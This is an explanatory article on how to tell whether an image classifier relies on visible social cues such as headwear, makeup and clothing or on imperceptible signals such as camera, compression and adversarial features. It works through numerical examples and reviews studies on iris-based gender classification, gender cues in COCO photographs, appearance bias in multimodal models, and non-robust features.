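# Visible social cues or imperceptible signals: finding out what an image classifier relies on

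## What are the two explanations, and why can accuracy not choose between them?

An image classifier is a program that assigns pictures to categories. Many classifiers sort pictures of objects, while others sort pictures of people by age, sex or state of health, and sometimes by traits that nobody expected a picture to reveal. When such a program does better than guessing, there are usually two competing explanations. It may rely on a social cue, which is a visible feature that comes from custom, choice or self-presentation, such as headwear, clothing, makeup, hairstyle or pose. Or it may rely on an imperceptible signal, which is information in the pixels that a classifier can use but that people do not detect above chance under stated viewing conditions.

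Suppose a program sorts photographs of people into two groups, A and B, and classifies 80% of new photographs correctly. Members of A wear headwear more often than members of B, so the program may rely on headwear. But the photographs of A may also contain a faint regularity that no viewer would notice, and the program may rely on that instead. Both explanations are consistent with 80% accuracy.

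### How a classifier learns from pixels

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which pass those numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights and combines the results into a new set of numbers for the next layer. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) describe the usual arrangement in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. All the layers but the last turn the image into a list of features, and the last layer gives each feature a weight and adds up the results to make a prediction. During training, the developers feed in images with known labels, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. No one tells the network what makes a person a member of A. The features also have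 no names, so a developer cannot search the list for "headwear".

The developers then measure accuracy on images kept out of training, normally a random share of the same collection. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy case in which this test does not reveal which rule a network has learned. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In every training picture the stars were at the top right or bottom left, the moons were at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. The network could therefore solve the task by shape, by location or by counting white pixels, and all three rules would score perfectly on test pictures from the same collection. When the researchers broke the link between location and object, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had relied on location.

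Location in that example is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change. A confound is a feature that varies with the label in the data and so can explain a prediction that someone has attributed to something else. In the study of cause and effect, "confounder" has a stricter meaning, a common cause of two things. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, recommends keeping the word for that meaning, but machine-learning papers often use it loosely. The same feature can be both a confound and a shortcut. Headwear is a confound for anyone who believes that the program recognises members of A by their faces, and it becomes a shortcut when fashions change and it stops predicting the label.

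Accuracy also depends on where the program draws the line between A and B, so many studies report the AUC instead. This is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive image (say, an A) above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, used it to measure how much in ordinary photographs correlates with gender. They took the labels "male" and "female" from the captions of COCO, a standard image collection. A network given the full images reached 0.934, and a far simpler model given only the average red, green and blue of each photograph still reached 0.58. They suggest that the simpler model probably beat guessing because many of the men stand on grassy sports fields while many of the women appear close up. So an AUC above 0.5 on new images is good evidence that something in the pictures correlates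 with the label, but it may be part of the background, such as grass.

### Where a signal comes from, and whether people can see it

The choice between "social cue" and "imperceptible signal" combines two questions that have separate answers. The first is what links the signal to the group, which could be social practice, the body, or how the images were acquired. The second is whether people can see the signal.

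Makeup is a clear example of a visible social cue. Kuehlkamp, Becker and Bowyer (2017), in *Gender-From-Iris or Gender-From-Mascara?*, found that mascara helped classifiers that were supposed to predict gender from the texture of the iris. Images also contain acquisition traces, which are marks left by the camera, scanner, settings, compression or processing rather than by the person in the picture. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, examined 47 encoders, networks that turn images into features for other programs to use. From those features, they could identify the make of camera and how strongly software had compressed the picture, well above chance, even though the differences were often too subtle to see.

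An acquisition trace can nonetheless have a social cause. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared camera settings with subject matter in about 40 million web images that still had their camera data. Photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and photographs of weddings differ from those of eyewear in aperture. Photographers' habits leave traces in the pixels. If two groups of people bought different phones, their photographs would also carry different traces.

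The survey distinguishes between world-induced and sampling-induced correlations. If A and B use different phones, the correlation is world-induced, and a new set of their photographs would show it again. If a researcher happened to take A's pictures from one website and B's from another that compresses images more, the correlation is sampling-induced and exists only in that dataset. The table sorts examples by what links the signal to the group, which may differ from what physically produced the signal.

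| What ties the signal to the group | People can see it | People cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Social practice | Headwear; mascara (Kuehlkamp and colleagues) | A faint camera pattern, where two groups use different phones |
| The body | Wrinkles, as a sign of age | Whatever in a photograph of the retina lets a network predict sex (Glocker and colleagues) |
| Image acquisition | A hospital's metal token on its X-rays (Geirhos and colleagues) | Compression traces of the kind Ramos and colleagues studied, where the two groups' pictures come from different websites |

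Some cases fit both rows. Networks can also predict from the retina whether a person smokes, which is a habit that leaves marks on the body. Whether a case belongs in the right-hand column depends on who is looking. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, three radiologists with more than ten years' experience judged the sex, age and race of patients from 480 chest X-rays without practising the task, and the researchers concluded that their model encoded this information beyond human levels. Radiologists who had practised might have done better. The prediction of patients' race from X-rays, which Gichoya and colleagues reported in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, probably belongs in that column, though its row is disputed.

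### Two classifiers with the same score

The phone example is worth doing with numbers. Suppose there are 500 photographs of A and 500 of B. Headwear appears in 400 of the A photographs and 100 of the B photographs. A faint camera pattern, which viewers cannot detect, is likewise present in 400 of A and 100 of B, because more people in A own the phone that produces it. Within each group, headwear and phone have nothing to do with each other. The counts then come out like this:

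| In the photograph | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Headwear and pattern | 320 | 20 |
| Headwear only | 80 | 80 |
| Pattern only | 80 | 80 |
| Neither | 20 | 320 |

Classifier H answers "A" whenever it finds headwear and "B" otherwise. It classifies 400 members of A and 400 members of B correctly, so its accuracy is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Classifier P does the same with the pattern and also gets 800 right. The two classifiers also have the same AUC. For each, the probability that a random A photograph has the cue and a random B photograph lacks it is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The two photographs tie with probability 0.32, and a tie counts half, so the AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

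In 200 of the photographs, headwear suggests the wrong group: 100 show members of A without it, and 100 show members of B with it. H classifies by headwear, so it gets all 200 wrong. P classifies by the camera pattern, which is present in 80 of the 100 photographs of A and absent from 80 of the 100 photographs of B, so it gets 160 right. H's accuracy on these photographs is therefore 0% and P's is 80%, although their overall scores are the same.

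This result assumes that headwear and phone are unrelated within each group. If they were related, for example because the more traditional members of A also favoured one brand, P would do badly on those 200 photographs too, and in the extreme case it would score 0%, like H. It also helps that people can sort the photographs by headwear just by looking, which they can't do with the pattern.

A classifier may use both cues. Suppose C gives one point for headwear and one for the pattern, then answers "A" with two points, "B" with none, and tosses a coin with one. The cues agree on 680 photographs, and C is right on 640 of those. On the other 320, the coin toss is right 160 times on average. C is therefore also right 80% of the time, though its AUC, at about 0.90, is higher than that of H or P. On the 200 awkward photographs, it scores 40%. An intermediate result like this could easily be misread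 as a weak version of H, although half the evidence in C comes from the phone.

We cannot tell from the counts which of the two training would produce, because both cues predict the group equally well. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, studied this situation with artificial data containing two features, each of which gave the right label 90% of the time. Their networks tended to rely on the feature that was easier to extract, and if the difference in ease was large enough, they did so even when that feature predicted the label less well. In test pictures containing a circle and a square, a standard network relied more on whichever shape took up more of the image. Headwear covers a fair part of a portrait, while a camera pattern is faint but may run across the whole frame, so it is hard to guess without an experiment which one a classifier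 would rely on.

### Available and used

Both cues are available in the 1,000 photographs, in the sense that some classifier could learn the label from either. A signal is used only if changing it changes the output of the classifier under study. H uses headwear and makes no use of the pattern, however much information the pattern holds. (Hermann and colleagues say "availability" for ease of extraction, which is a different idea.)

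People often assume that a network uses any information its features contain, and Glocker and colleagues explain why this doesn't follow. A common test takes a network trained for one task, keeps its features, and fits a new final layer to predict something else, such as a patient's sex. If that works, the information is in the features. But suppose a network describes each picture by two numbers, whose sum gives the disease and whose difference gives the sex. Both predictions need both numbers. If the sum and difference are unrelated, the disease prediction is independent of the patient's sex, even though a new final layer could predict the sex from the same two numbers.

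Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, studied 230,697 chest X-rays from one hospital, using the features of six networks. They subtracted from the features whatever a linear formula could predict from a given attribute, then refitted a simple classifier for each of ten findings and measured how far its AUC fell. Sex was easy to read from the features, with an AUC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the classifiers' AUC by less than 0.001 on average. Heart failure was harder to read, with an AUC of 0.774, yet removing it lowered their AUC by 0.018.

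This is good evidence that readability is a poor guide to importance, but weaker evidence about which attributes a classifier uses. In the A/B example, if we remove headwear from the data and refit H, the new classifier can learn the camera pattern and score 80% again, even though H relied only on headwear. A small drop after refitting therefore shows only that the attribute isn't needed for the task. The subtraction was also linear, and a small neural network could still recover sex from the altered features with an AUC of 0.97. Kim and colleagues therefore claim only "linear use", though a nonlinear removal they tried on five of the attributes ranked those five in the same order.

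### What hangs on the answer

In practice, the difference matters most for how the program will perform next year. If members of A stop wearing headwear and members of B dress as before, H gets all 500 members of A wrong, plus the 100 members of B who wear it, so its accuracy falls to 40% while P's stays at 80%. If members of B instead switch to A's phones, so that the pattern appears in 400 photographs of each group, P's accuracy falls to 50% and H's does not change.

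Stojnić and colleagues deliberately created the camera version of this. They recompressed a standard collection of object photographs with 22 different JPEG settings, assigned each class of object its own setting, and varied how often the images followed that assignment. Networks trained with a strong link between class and setting did worse on ordinary test images than networks trained with no link. But their accuracy on test images recompressed according to the same scheme rose as the link grew stronger, so testing only on those images would have made the networks appear to improve.

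Neither H nor P supports a conclusion about the faces or bodies of A, since the program has found out about dress if H is true and about phones if P is. The mistake is easier to make with P, because a signal that no viewer can identify can seem biological. Only a bodily signal, meaning a feature of a person's anatomy or physiology whether or not people can see it, would support a claim about bodies, and anyone who makes that claim has to rule out both of the other rows of the table. Meister and colleagues go further and doubt that their own classifier's output represents gender at all. It could equally represent the sort of person who tends to hold an umbrella in photographs.

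The two explanations also call for different repairs. To stop a program from relying on headwear, a developer can balance the data, for instance by keeping 100 people with headwear and 100 without from each group. Headwear then predicts nothing, and H scores 50% on the 400 photographs that remain. P still scores 80% on them, so if the program was P, the developer has thrown away 600 photographs for no benefit. Stojnić and colleagues had most success against camera and compression traces when they randomly altered the colours of the training images, blurred them, and converted them to grey. Blurring alone weakened the networks' sensitivity to compression and other processing but did little about the camera. A correction aimed at compression alone, applied after training, also reduced sensitivity to traces it did not target, so a developer may not need to know which trace is at fault. These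 tests used photographs of objects, and results for photographs of people could differ. The random changes would probably have little effect on H in any case, because headwear is still recognisable in a grey, slightly blurred photograph.

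## How far can clothing, makeup and other visible social cues carry a classifier?

Classifier H, which relied on headwear alone, was hypothetical, but researchers have found real classifiers that work in much the same way. Most of the measurements concern gender, probably because gender labels are easy to collect and because men and women differ in dress, hair and makeup largely by custom. One of the most instructive cases involves the iris of the eye, which hardly anyone styles.

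### Mascara and the iris

Iris scanners photograph the eye in near-infrared light. Software finds the coloured ring, unrolls it into a rectangular strip, and marks where eyelids or lashes cover it on an "occlusion mask". Between 2007 and 2016, several groups trained classifiers to predict gender from iris images and reported accuracies from 48% to 96.67%. Tapia, Perez and Bowyer reported the highest figure in 2014, but nobody had described how the texture of men's and women's irises differs. In 2017, Kuehlkamp, Bowyer and a colleague found two faults that could have raised the earlier figures.

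Many of the earlier studies also had a fault unrelated to makeup. They used photographs of the same people in both the training set and the test set, so a network could do well by memorising individual eyes. Kuehlkamp and colleagues ran the same experiment on two versions of a public collection. On the version with repeated eyes, accuracy averaged 77% over ten random splits into training and test images, and a single lucky split could reach 100%. On the version where no one appeared in both sets, it averaged 61%. The two versions contain different numbers of people, so memorisation may not explain the whole 16-point gap, but it is the most likely reason for most of it.

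The other fault was makeup. The version that kept people separate has 3,000 images, from 750 men and 750 women. Kuehlkamp and colleagues checked them for mascara or eyeliner and found it in just over 60% of the women's images and none of the men's. A program that detected makeup perfectly and did nothing else would correctly classify all the men's images and just over 60% of the women's, which gives an accuracy of just over 80% without any information about the iris.

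They then varied what the program received and which women were in the data:

| What the program received | People in the data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average brightness | Men and women without makeup | About 50% |
| Average brightness | Men and made-up women | Just over 60% |
| Occlusion mask only | Everyone | About 60% |
| Unrolled iris | Everyone | About 60% |
| Unrolled iris | Men and made-up women | 64% |
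| Whole eye | Everyone | About 80% |
| Whole eye | Men and made-up women | 88% |

The brightness test used a simple threshold instead of a neural network, classifying darker images as women and lighter ones as men. It worked for women wearing makeup because mascara darkens the image, but failed for women without makeup because their images were on average as bright as the men's.

The mask test is more surprising, since the mask contains no iris texture and still did about as well as the iris itself. Kuehlkamp and colleagues suggest two ways mascara could affect the data. It makes lashes thicker and darker, so the software detects more of them and the masked area grows. Any lashes the software misses stay in the strip, where they are darker than bare lashes would be. However, the researchers did not repeat the mask test without the women wearing makeup, so some of that 60% could come from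 differences in eyelids or bare lashes.

With whole-eye pictures of everyone, the networks reached about 80%, close to the score of a perfect makeup detector. That may be a coincidence, but the networks trained on everyone were also right most often about women wearing makeup and least often about women without it, who correspond to the members of A without headwear in the earlier example. This is fairly good evidence that the networks used makeup, but not proof, because the women with makeup may differ from those without it in other ways.

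Texture seems to have contributed little. The networks reached their usual accuracy with whole-eye pictures of only 60 by 69 pixels, which are too small to show fine detail. The best result from the unrolled iris, 66%, came from counting small local patterns, but that test still included the women wearing makeup. It therefore remained unknown how much gender information the iris itself contains, and Kuehlkamp and colleagues asked for a new collection of images without mascara.

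Later studies again reported high accuracies. *A Study of Gender Classification Techniques Based on Iris Images* (Hasan and Mstafa, 2022) surveys several from 2019. Tapia and Perez reached 93.45% for left eyes and 95.45% for right eyes, apparently on the same collection that Kuehlkamp and colleagues had checked for makeup. Tapia and Arellano reached 94.6% and 91.33% while keeping the people in training and test sets separate. If makeup is as common in their images as in the earlier collection, it cannot explain these figures alone, because even a perfect makeup detector would classify gender correctly only about 80% of the time. Either the iris contains a bodily signal that the 2017 methods missed, or something else in the pictures or the testing raised the scores. Keeping people separate prevents overlap between training and test sets, but ruling out the influence of makeup still requires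 a check for it.

The highest figure in this group, 98.88%, is the hardest to interpret. Khalifa and co-workers started with 3,000 images and added altered copies to produce 9,000 for training, 3,000 for testing and 3,000 for verification. If copies of the same photograph were in both the training and testing sets, the network could again have scored well by memorising eyes.

### What ordinary photographs reveal about gender

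An iris image shows little besides an eye, while an ordinary photograph also shows clothes, posture, setting and objects. To find out how much each of these reveals, Meister and colleagues hid different parts of the photographs in COCO, trained a new network on each altered set, and tested it on photographs altered in the same way.

| What the network received | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 0.934 |
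| The person on a black background | 0.927 |
| The photograph with the person blacked out along the outline | 0.796 |
| The person's silhouette, white on black | 0.748 |
| The photograph with a black rectangle over the person | 0.708 |
| A white rectangle on black where the person was | 0.580 |

Removing the background made almost no difference, but removing the person left an AUC well above 0.5. The silhouette probably does well because it shows the outline of hair and clothes. Even the plain white rectangle carries some information, since women fill 18% of the picture on average and men 13%. Posture also has an effect. A network given only the positions of 17 points on the body, such as the joints, reached 0.648, and still reached 0.580 when all the figures had the same size and place in the frame. Small figures in motion tended to be classified as men, and larger ones standing still as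 women.

The objects in a photograph are informative too. Meister and colleagues gave a simple model only a list of which of COCO's 80 kinds of object were present, and it reached 0.754. Ties, skateboards and snowboards counted towards "male", while handbags, hair driers and teddy bears counted towards "female". A model given just ten objects chosen at random reached 0.580.

The photographs were shrunk to separate colour from shape. At 28 by 28 pixels, a network scored 0.619 on colour images but only 0.519 on greyscale ones, so nearly all the remaining information was in the colours. At 7 by 7 pixels, where no person or object is recognisable, the score on colour images was still 0.592.

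These cues seem to reflect how people photograph men and women in general. A network trained on COCO reached 0.912 on whole photographs from OpenImages, a separate collection, so the full result is unlikely to depend on a quirk in how one research group collected its pictures.

Meister and colleagues trained a new network for each alteration, so their results show which cues are available but not which ones the network trained on whole photographs used. That network may have relied on faces and hair and ignored the skateboards.

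The study's definitions also prevent it from deciding between social cues and imperceptible signals. The researchers looked only for cues that a network can learn and that have a counterpart people can understand, such as colour or shape. They excluded, for example, a correlation between gender and one particular pixel, which they considered a less pressing fairness concern. So they never tested for imperceptible signals, and the design doesn't keep such signals out of the results. The cut-out person that gave 0.927 includes a face, a body, hair and clothes, along with any faint camera or compression traces in those pixels.

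### Changing one feature at a time

To find out whether a classifier uses a cue, a researcher has to change the cue and keep the rest of the picture the same. Comparing different people is a weaker test. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) found that a gender classifier correctly classified 92% of darker-skinned women with long hair but only 75% of those with short hair. This suggests that the classifier relies on hair, but accuracy still differed across groups when classifiers were given only faces cropped to exclude hair, so hair cannot fully explain the differences.

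*Explainability Requires Interactivity* (2021) edited single portraits and passed them to FairFace, a gender classifier. Adding makeup barely changed the output. When the edit also shortened the hair, the hair had a much larger effect than the makeup. Removing most of a man's beard changed the output to "female". These are single examples and do not show how often the same edit would have the same effect.

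*StylisticBias* (Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea on a far larger scale to multimodal large language models, which take a picture and a written question and answer in text. An image generator produced 500 portraits, all from the front, with a neutral expression, on a white background and without makeup, glasses or headwear. An image editor then changed one feature at a time, which gave about 50 versions of each face. The researchers checked 90% of the pictures by eye, found 98% of those acceptable, and regenerated the rest.

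The six models had to choose between two descriptions of the person, such as "wealthy" or "poor", in each of 25 questions. Each model answered every question 12 times, with the options in different orders. The measure is the shift in the share of favourable answers between the original portrait and the edited one. If a model chose "wealthy" 6 times out of 12 for the original and 9 times for the edited portrait, the shift would be 0.25.

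Averaged over all models and questions, a full beard on a man shifted the answers by +0.075 and red lipstick on a woman by +0.068. Messy hair shifted them by −0.053 for men and −0.069 for women. Freckles, moles and most changes of hair colour had almost no effect. The question mattered more than the edit. The average shift was about +0.244 for "stylish" and +0.114 for "wealthy", and close to zero for "honest" and "loyal". The models evidently rely on appearance most when the question is about appearance or status.

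Kolli and colleagues report that about 15 attributes account for nearly 80% of the total effect. They tested 34, so the effect is less concentrated than this may sound. If all 34 had the same effect, it would take 28 to reach 80%.

Nine of the 34 are outfits, and judging by the average shifts that Kolli and colleagues list, outfits make up more than half of the total. The comparison is also weakest for outfits. The original portraits show only the head and shoulders, but clothing requires a full-body picture, so changing the clothes also changes the framing and reveals the person's build. Part of the effect credited to clothing may come from those changes, and Kolli and colleagues warn readers to keep the difference in mind. A full-body picture of each person in neutral clothes would have helped as a second baseline.

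Comparing one outfit with another avoids most of the problem, because both pictures show the whole body. For thin people, business clothes shifted the answers by +0.094 and worn or distressed clothes by −0.182, a difference of 0.276 that framing can hardly explain. Clothing clearly affects these models' answers, but it is uncertain how its effect ranks against those of beards, lipstick and glasses, and how far the 80% figure depends on it.

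Editing software may also leave its own traces in a picture, and checking by eye finds only the visible ones. The usual control is a sham edit, which passes an image through the same software without changing its visible content. Kolli and colleagues do not describe one, but their weakest edits partly serve the purpose. Turning the hair brown used the same editor on each portrait and shifted the average answer by at most about 0.002 for either gender. The editor's traces therefore probably do not explain a shift of 0.07, though an average near zero can hide shifts in opposite directions.

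*StylisticBias* thus gives good evidence that current models use visible social cues, but it does not measure accuracy, because there is no correct answer to whether an artificial person is loyal. Its shifts therefore cannot be compared with the 88% for made-up eyes or the AUC of 0.934 for COCO.

The same cue can also matter much less in a different task. Face-recognition systems decide whether two photographs show the same person, and people change their makeup and hair from day to day, so a system that relied on these would often fail. *CounterFace* (2024) tested six such systems on artificial faces with edited features. Heavy makeup, lipstick or a different hairstyle mostly did not affect the commercial and newer open-source systems, while sunglasses and face masks caused problems for all six. Hair can still affect recognition by covering the face. Face-recognition systems are known to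 make more errors with women than with men, but *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues, 2022) found that most of that gap disappeared when the test data were balanced for how hairstyles cover the face.

### Headwear

Few studies appear to have measured how headwear, an obvious social cue, affects classifiers. *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022), a review of standards for identity photographs, reports that nobody had investigated how head coverings affect face recognition. According to the review, a covering that hides only hair should have little effect, but one that hides or shades the eyebrows or cheeks should reduce accuracy somewhat.

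Studies that touch on headwear tend to mix its effect with something else or involve very few people. *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020) removed all photographs in which hair or a hat covered a tenth or more of the forehead region. Recognition improved for both men and women, but the difference between them did not shrink. The filter treated hats and hair alike, so the result doesn't show the effect of either one alone.

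*Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (2025) measures how the pixels that most influence face-recognition models are distributed across regions of the image. Hats appear to occupy about 2% of all pixels and about 1% of the most influential ones, while the face occupies 27% of all pixels and nearly half of the most influential ones. But these are averages, so if few of the people wore hats, we can learn little from them about the pictures with hats. *Two-Factor Authentication Smart Entryway Using Modified LBPH Algorithm* (2025) compares a door-entry system's results for users with and without head coverings, but the test had only three enrolled users, and the score for covered heads seems to come from one of them.

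*Comparative evaluation of AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG16, and ResNet50* trained four standard networks to tell men from women on 170 smartphone portraits. The portraits showed 68 men and 102 women, 78 of whom wore a hijab, a headscarf that covers the hair. A program that labelled everyone in a hijab a woman and everyone else a man would be right about 78 women and all 68 men, or 146 of the 170 people (86%).

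The four networks scored between 92.5% and 100% on 40 validation photographs, so the worst and the best were only three photographs apart. Headwear could have provided most of that accuracy, but a network could instead have learned differences between men's and women's faces. The women without a hijab can help show which cue a network used, but there are only 24 of them in the whole collection.

Conversely, a program may report headwear that isn't there. *FACET* (2023), a collection for testing whether vision programs work equally well for different people, includes labels for headscarves and for hats or caps. It includes the headscarf label because of an earlier finding that a model gave the label "hijab" far more often to lighter-skinned faces than to darker-skinned faces in a well-known set of photographs. Nobody knew how many of the people pictured were wearing a hijab, so the finding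 could reflect a bias in the model or the contents of the photographs.

*Cultural Counterfactuals* (Howard, Su and Fraser, 2026) provides nearly 60,000 artificial images for testing how vision-language models respond to religion, nationality and wealth. The images show the same person in different real settings, so comparing them measures the effect of the surroundings. A test of headwear would need to keep the setting the same and change what the person wears.

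When Kolli and colleagues changed headwear, a baseball cap shifted their models' answers by −0.003 for men and −0.013 for women, and a beanie by −0.007 and +0.003, all far smaller than the effect of lipstick or a beard. They also generated portraits with hats and headscarves, but reported results only for the cap and the beanie. A headscarf may have a larger effect because it may suggest a person's religion and origins, which a cap reveals little about. An average over 25 questions could hide that effect, since a headscarf could make a model more likely to answer "obedient" and less likely to answer "open-minded", and the two shifts would cancel out.

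## Can a classifier use signals that people cannot see?

Researchers can test the effect of a beard or lipstick because they know what to edit. Signals that people cannot see are harder to test because the pictures also contain visible content that could explain the result. The most direct evidence that classifiers use such signals comes from an experiment that made the visible content useless for learning the right labels. It used photographs of animals and objects, not people.

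### Training on labels that look wrong

The experiment uses adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. For each pixel, a program calculates which direction of change would raise the network's score for a chosen wrong class. It shifts each pixel slightly in that direction, then repeats the process. The altered image looks almost exactly like the original.

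In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the alterations behind these errors change signals that really do predict the class. Many researchers had regarded the errors as aberrations caused by chance patterns in the training data or by the mathematics of images with so many pixels. In the paper's definitions, the label y is +1 or −1, and a feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is above zero on average, which means the number tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if that average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the most harmful small change to every image. A useful feature that fails this test is called non-robust. For example, if y·f(x) averages 0.2 and a tiny change to each picture can lower it by 0.5,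 the feature predicts the label in ordinary pictures, but an adversary can reverse the relationship by lowering the average to −0.3.

These definitions concern the size of a change, not human sight. To connect the two, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets whose labels looked wrong to people. They started with CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, including cats and dogs. For each training picture, they chose a new class, altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labelled it as that class. A photograph that still looked like a dog could therefore be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

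They made two versions. In one, each new label was random, so it had almost no relation to the visible content. In the other, every class had a fixed replacement, so all dog images might be relabeled as cats. They repeated the experiment on a simplified version of ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on normal ImageNet pictures (simplified version) |
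|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% result is better evidence than the 63.3% result, although it is lower. In the version with fixed labels, visible content predicted the training labels perfectly but would give the wrong answers in the test. A network that relied on visible content would label the test dogs as cats and score close to zero. To get 43.7% right, the network must have learned a good deal from the small alterations, even though an easy visible rule was available.

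Different networks also seem to pick up similar signals from the same photographs. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the version with fixed labels, and the types that learned most from it were also the ones most often fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network.

Two replies narrow the claim. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, noted that the alterations might contain faint versions of visible features, such as a trace of a cat's ears added to a dog. He found that such leakage could explain at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy in the version with random labels. Leakage is a less convincing explanation for the version with fixed labels, where the faint trace of a cat would have to outweigh a clearly visible dog. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that fool one network, do not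 transfer to others and do not teach a new network anything useful. A tiny change that fools a classifier therefore does not necessarily correspond to a real signal in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and their argument requires only some of the alterations to correspond to real signals.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) later questioned how general these signals are. It compared robust and non-robust features under four training methods, including ordinary training on labels. On CIFAR-10, the lowest usefulness score across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. The earlier measure, which covered only training on labels, gave almost equal scores of 0.854 and 0.823. Non-robust features may therefore be useful mainly to networks that learn from labels, which seriously limits any claim that they are basic properties of the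 objects in the pictures. This matters less here, because a program that sorts people into groups has usually learned from labels.

### Fine detail and scattered pixels

Some signals that people miss consist of fine detail. Any image can be described as a mixture of slow and rapid changes in brightness across it. The slow changes, or low frequencies, give the broad areas of light and dark, while the rapid changes, or high frequencies, give edges, texture and differences between neighbouring pixels.

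A computer can detect a high-frequency pattern that is much too faint to see by combining many pixels. For example, the brightness of a grey image of 200 by 200 pixels might alternate between 100 and 101, on a scale from 0 to 255, like the squares of a chessboard. Each pixel then differs from the average by 0.5. If every pixel also has random noise of about 5 levels, the noise is ten times as large as the pattern. A program can add up the pixels on the "white" squares and subtract those on the "black" squares. The pattern contributes 0.5 × 40,000 = 20,000 to the total, while the noise typically contributes only 5 × √40,000 = 1,000 because it partly cancels out. In the total, the pattern is therefore 20 times as large as the noise. A neural network's layers perform this kind of weighted sum, although the edges and textures in real photographs would make the pattern harder to find.

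Another reply to Ilyas and colleagues showed that models can learn from the high-frequency components of images, which Ilyas and colleagues considered consistent with their own findings. Networks trained on ImageNet also take shortcuts based on frequency. Stojnić and colleagues mention zebra stripes, which are easy to pick out in the frequency spectrum. The stripes are also easy to see, as are many other rapid changes in brightness, such as those in hair, eyelashes and woven fabric. A classifier that relies on high frequencies therefore does not necessarily rely on anything imperceptible, which limits what filtering can diagnose.

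In other cases people can see every pixel a classifier uses but cannot tell what they show. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) repeatedly masked the pixels that mattered least to a network's confidence until only 5% were left, or about 51 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture. One network classified 95.17% of the full test pictures correctly and 94.76% of the masked ones, and its average confidence was slightly higher on the masked pictures.

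Carter and colleagues then asked four people, who had seen no examples beforehand, to sort 100 of these masked pictures into the ten classes. They were right 19.2% of the time on average, well above the 10% expected from guessing but far below the roughly 94% that people achieve with full pictures. Carter and colleagues suggest that colour helped, because blue pixels could be sky behind an aeroplane or water around a ship. The masked pictures are therefore very hard for people to read, but not strictly imperceptible.

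The networks' success also needs careful interpretation. The procedure chose pixels that kept a network confident in its own prediction, so that network's high accuracy on them was almost guaranteed. Other networks trained on full pictures classified the same leftover pixels correctly only 26% to 29% of the time.

Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the leftover pixels alone, and these reached about 95% accuracy on leftover pixels from new pictures. However, the positions of the chosen pixels may have revealed the class. If the procedure tended to keep pixels near the top for ships and near the bottom for frogs, a new network could learn to classify pictures by these positions. Choosing 5% of the pixels at random avoids this problem, and new networks trained on such pictures still scored between 50% and 54%. This is a more reliable estimate of how much information a few scattered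 pixels contain. Carter and colleagues reported no human scores for randomly masked pictures, so we do not know how much of that information people could also have used.

On ImageNet, the leftover pixels were often along the borders of the photograph, outside the object, and in some pictures of traffic lights they were in the sky. In these cases, the network may have been using background that people can see in the full photograph but would not think relevant.

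### Traces of the camera and the file

Each stage of making a digital photograph can leave acquisition traces. The pixels of a sensor differ slightly in sensitivity, so a camera adds much the same faint pattern to all its pictures. It also adds random noise, which increases in dim light. Lenses darken the corners, bend straight lines and spread colours at the edges of objects. JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of simple patterns and rounds off the amount of each pattern, usually most coarsely for fine detail. Resizing calculates each new pixel from several old ones, which makes neighbouring pixels resemble each other in a regular way.

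Some programs are designed to detect these traces. *Beyond Real or Fake* (2026), a paper on the authenticity of photographs, describes a network that learns to give similar descriptions to pictures from the same sensor and different descriptions to edited pictures. Networks that pick up the traces without being trained to are the important cases for understanding what a classifier relies on.

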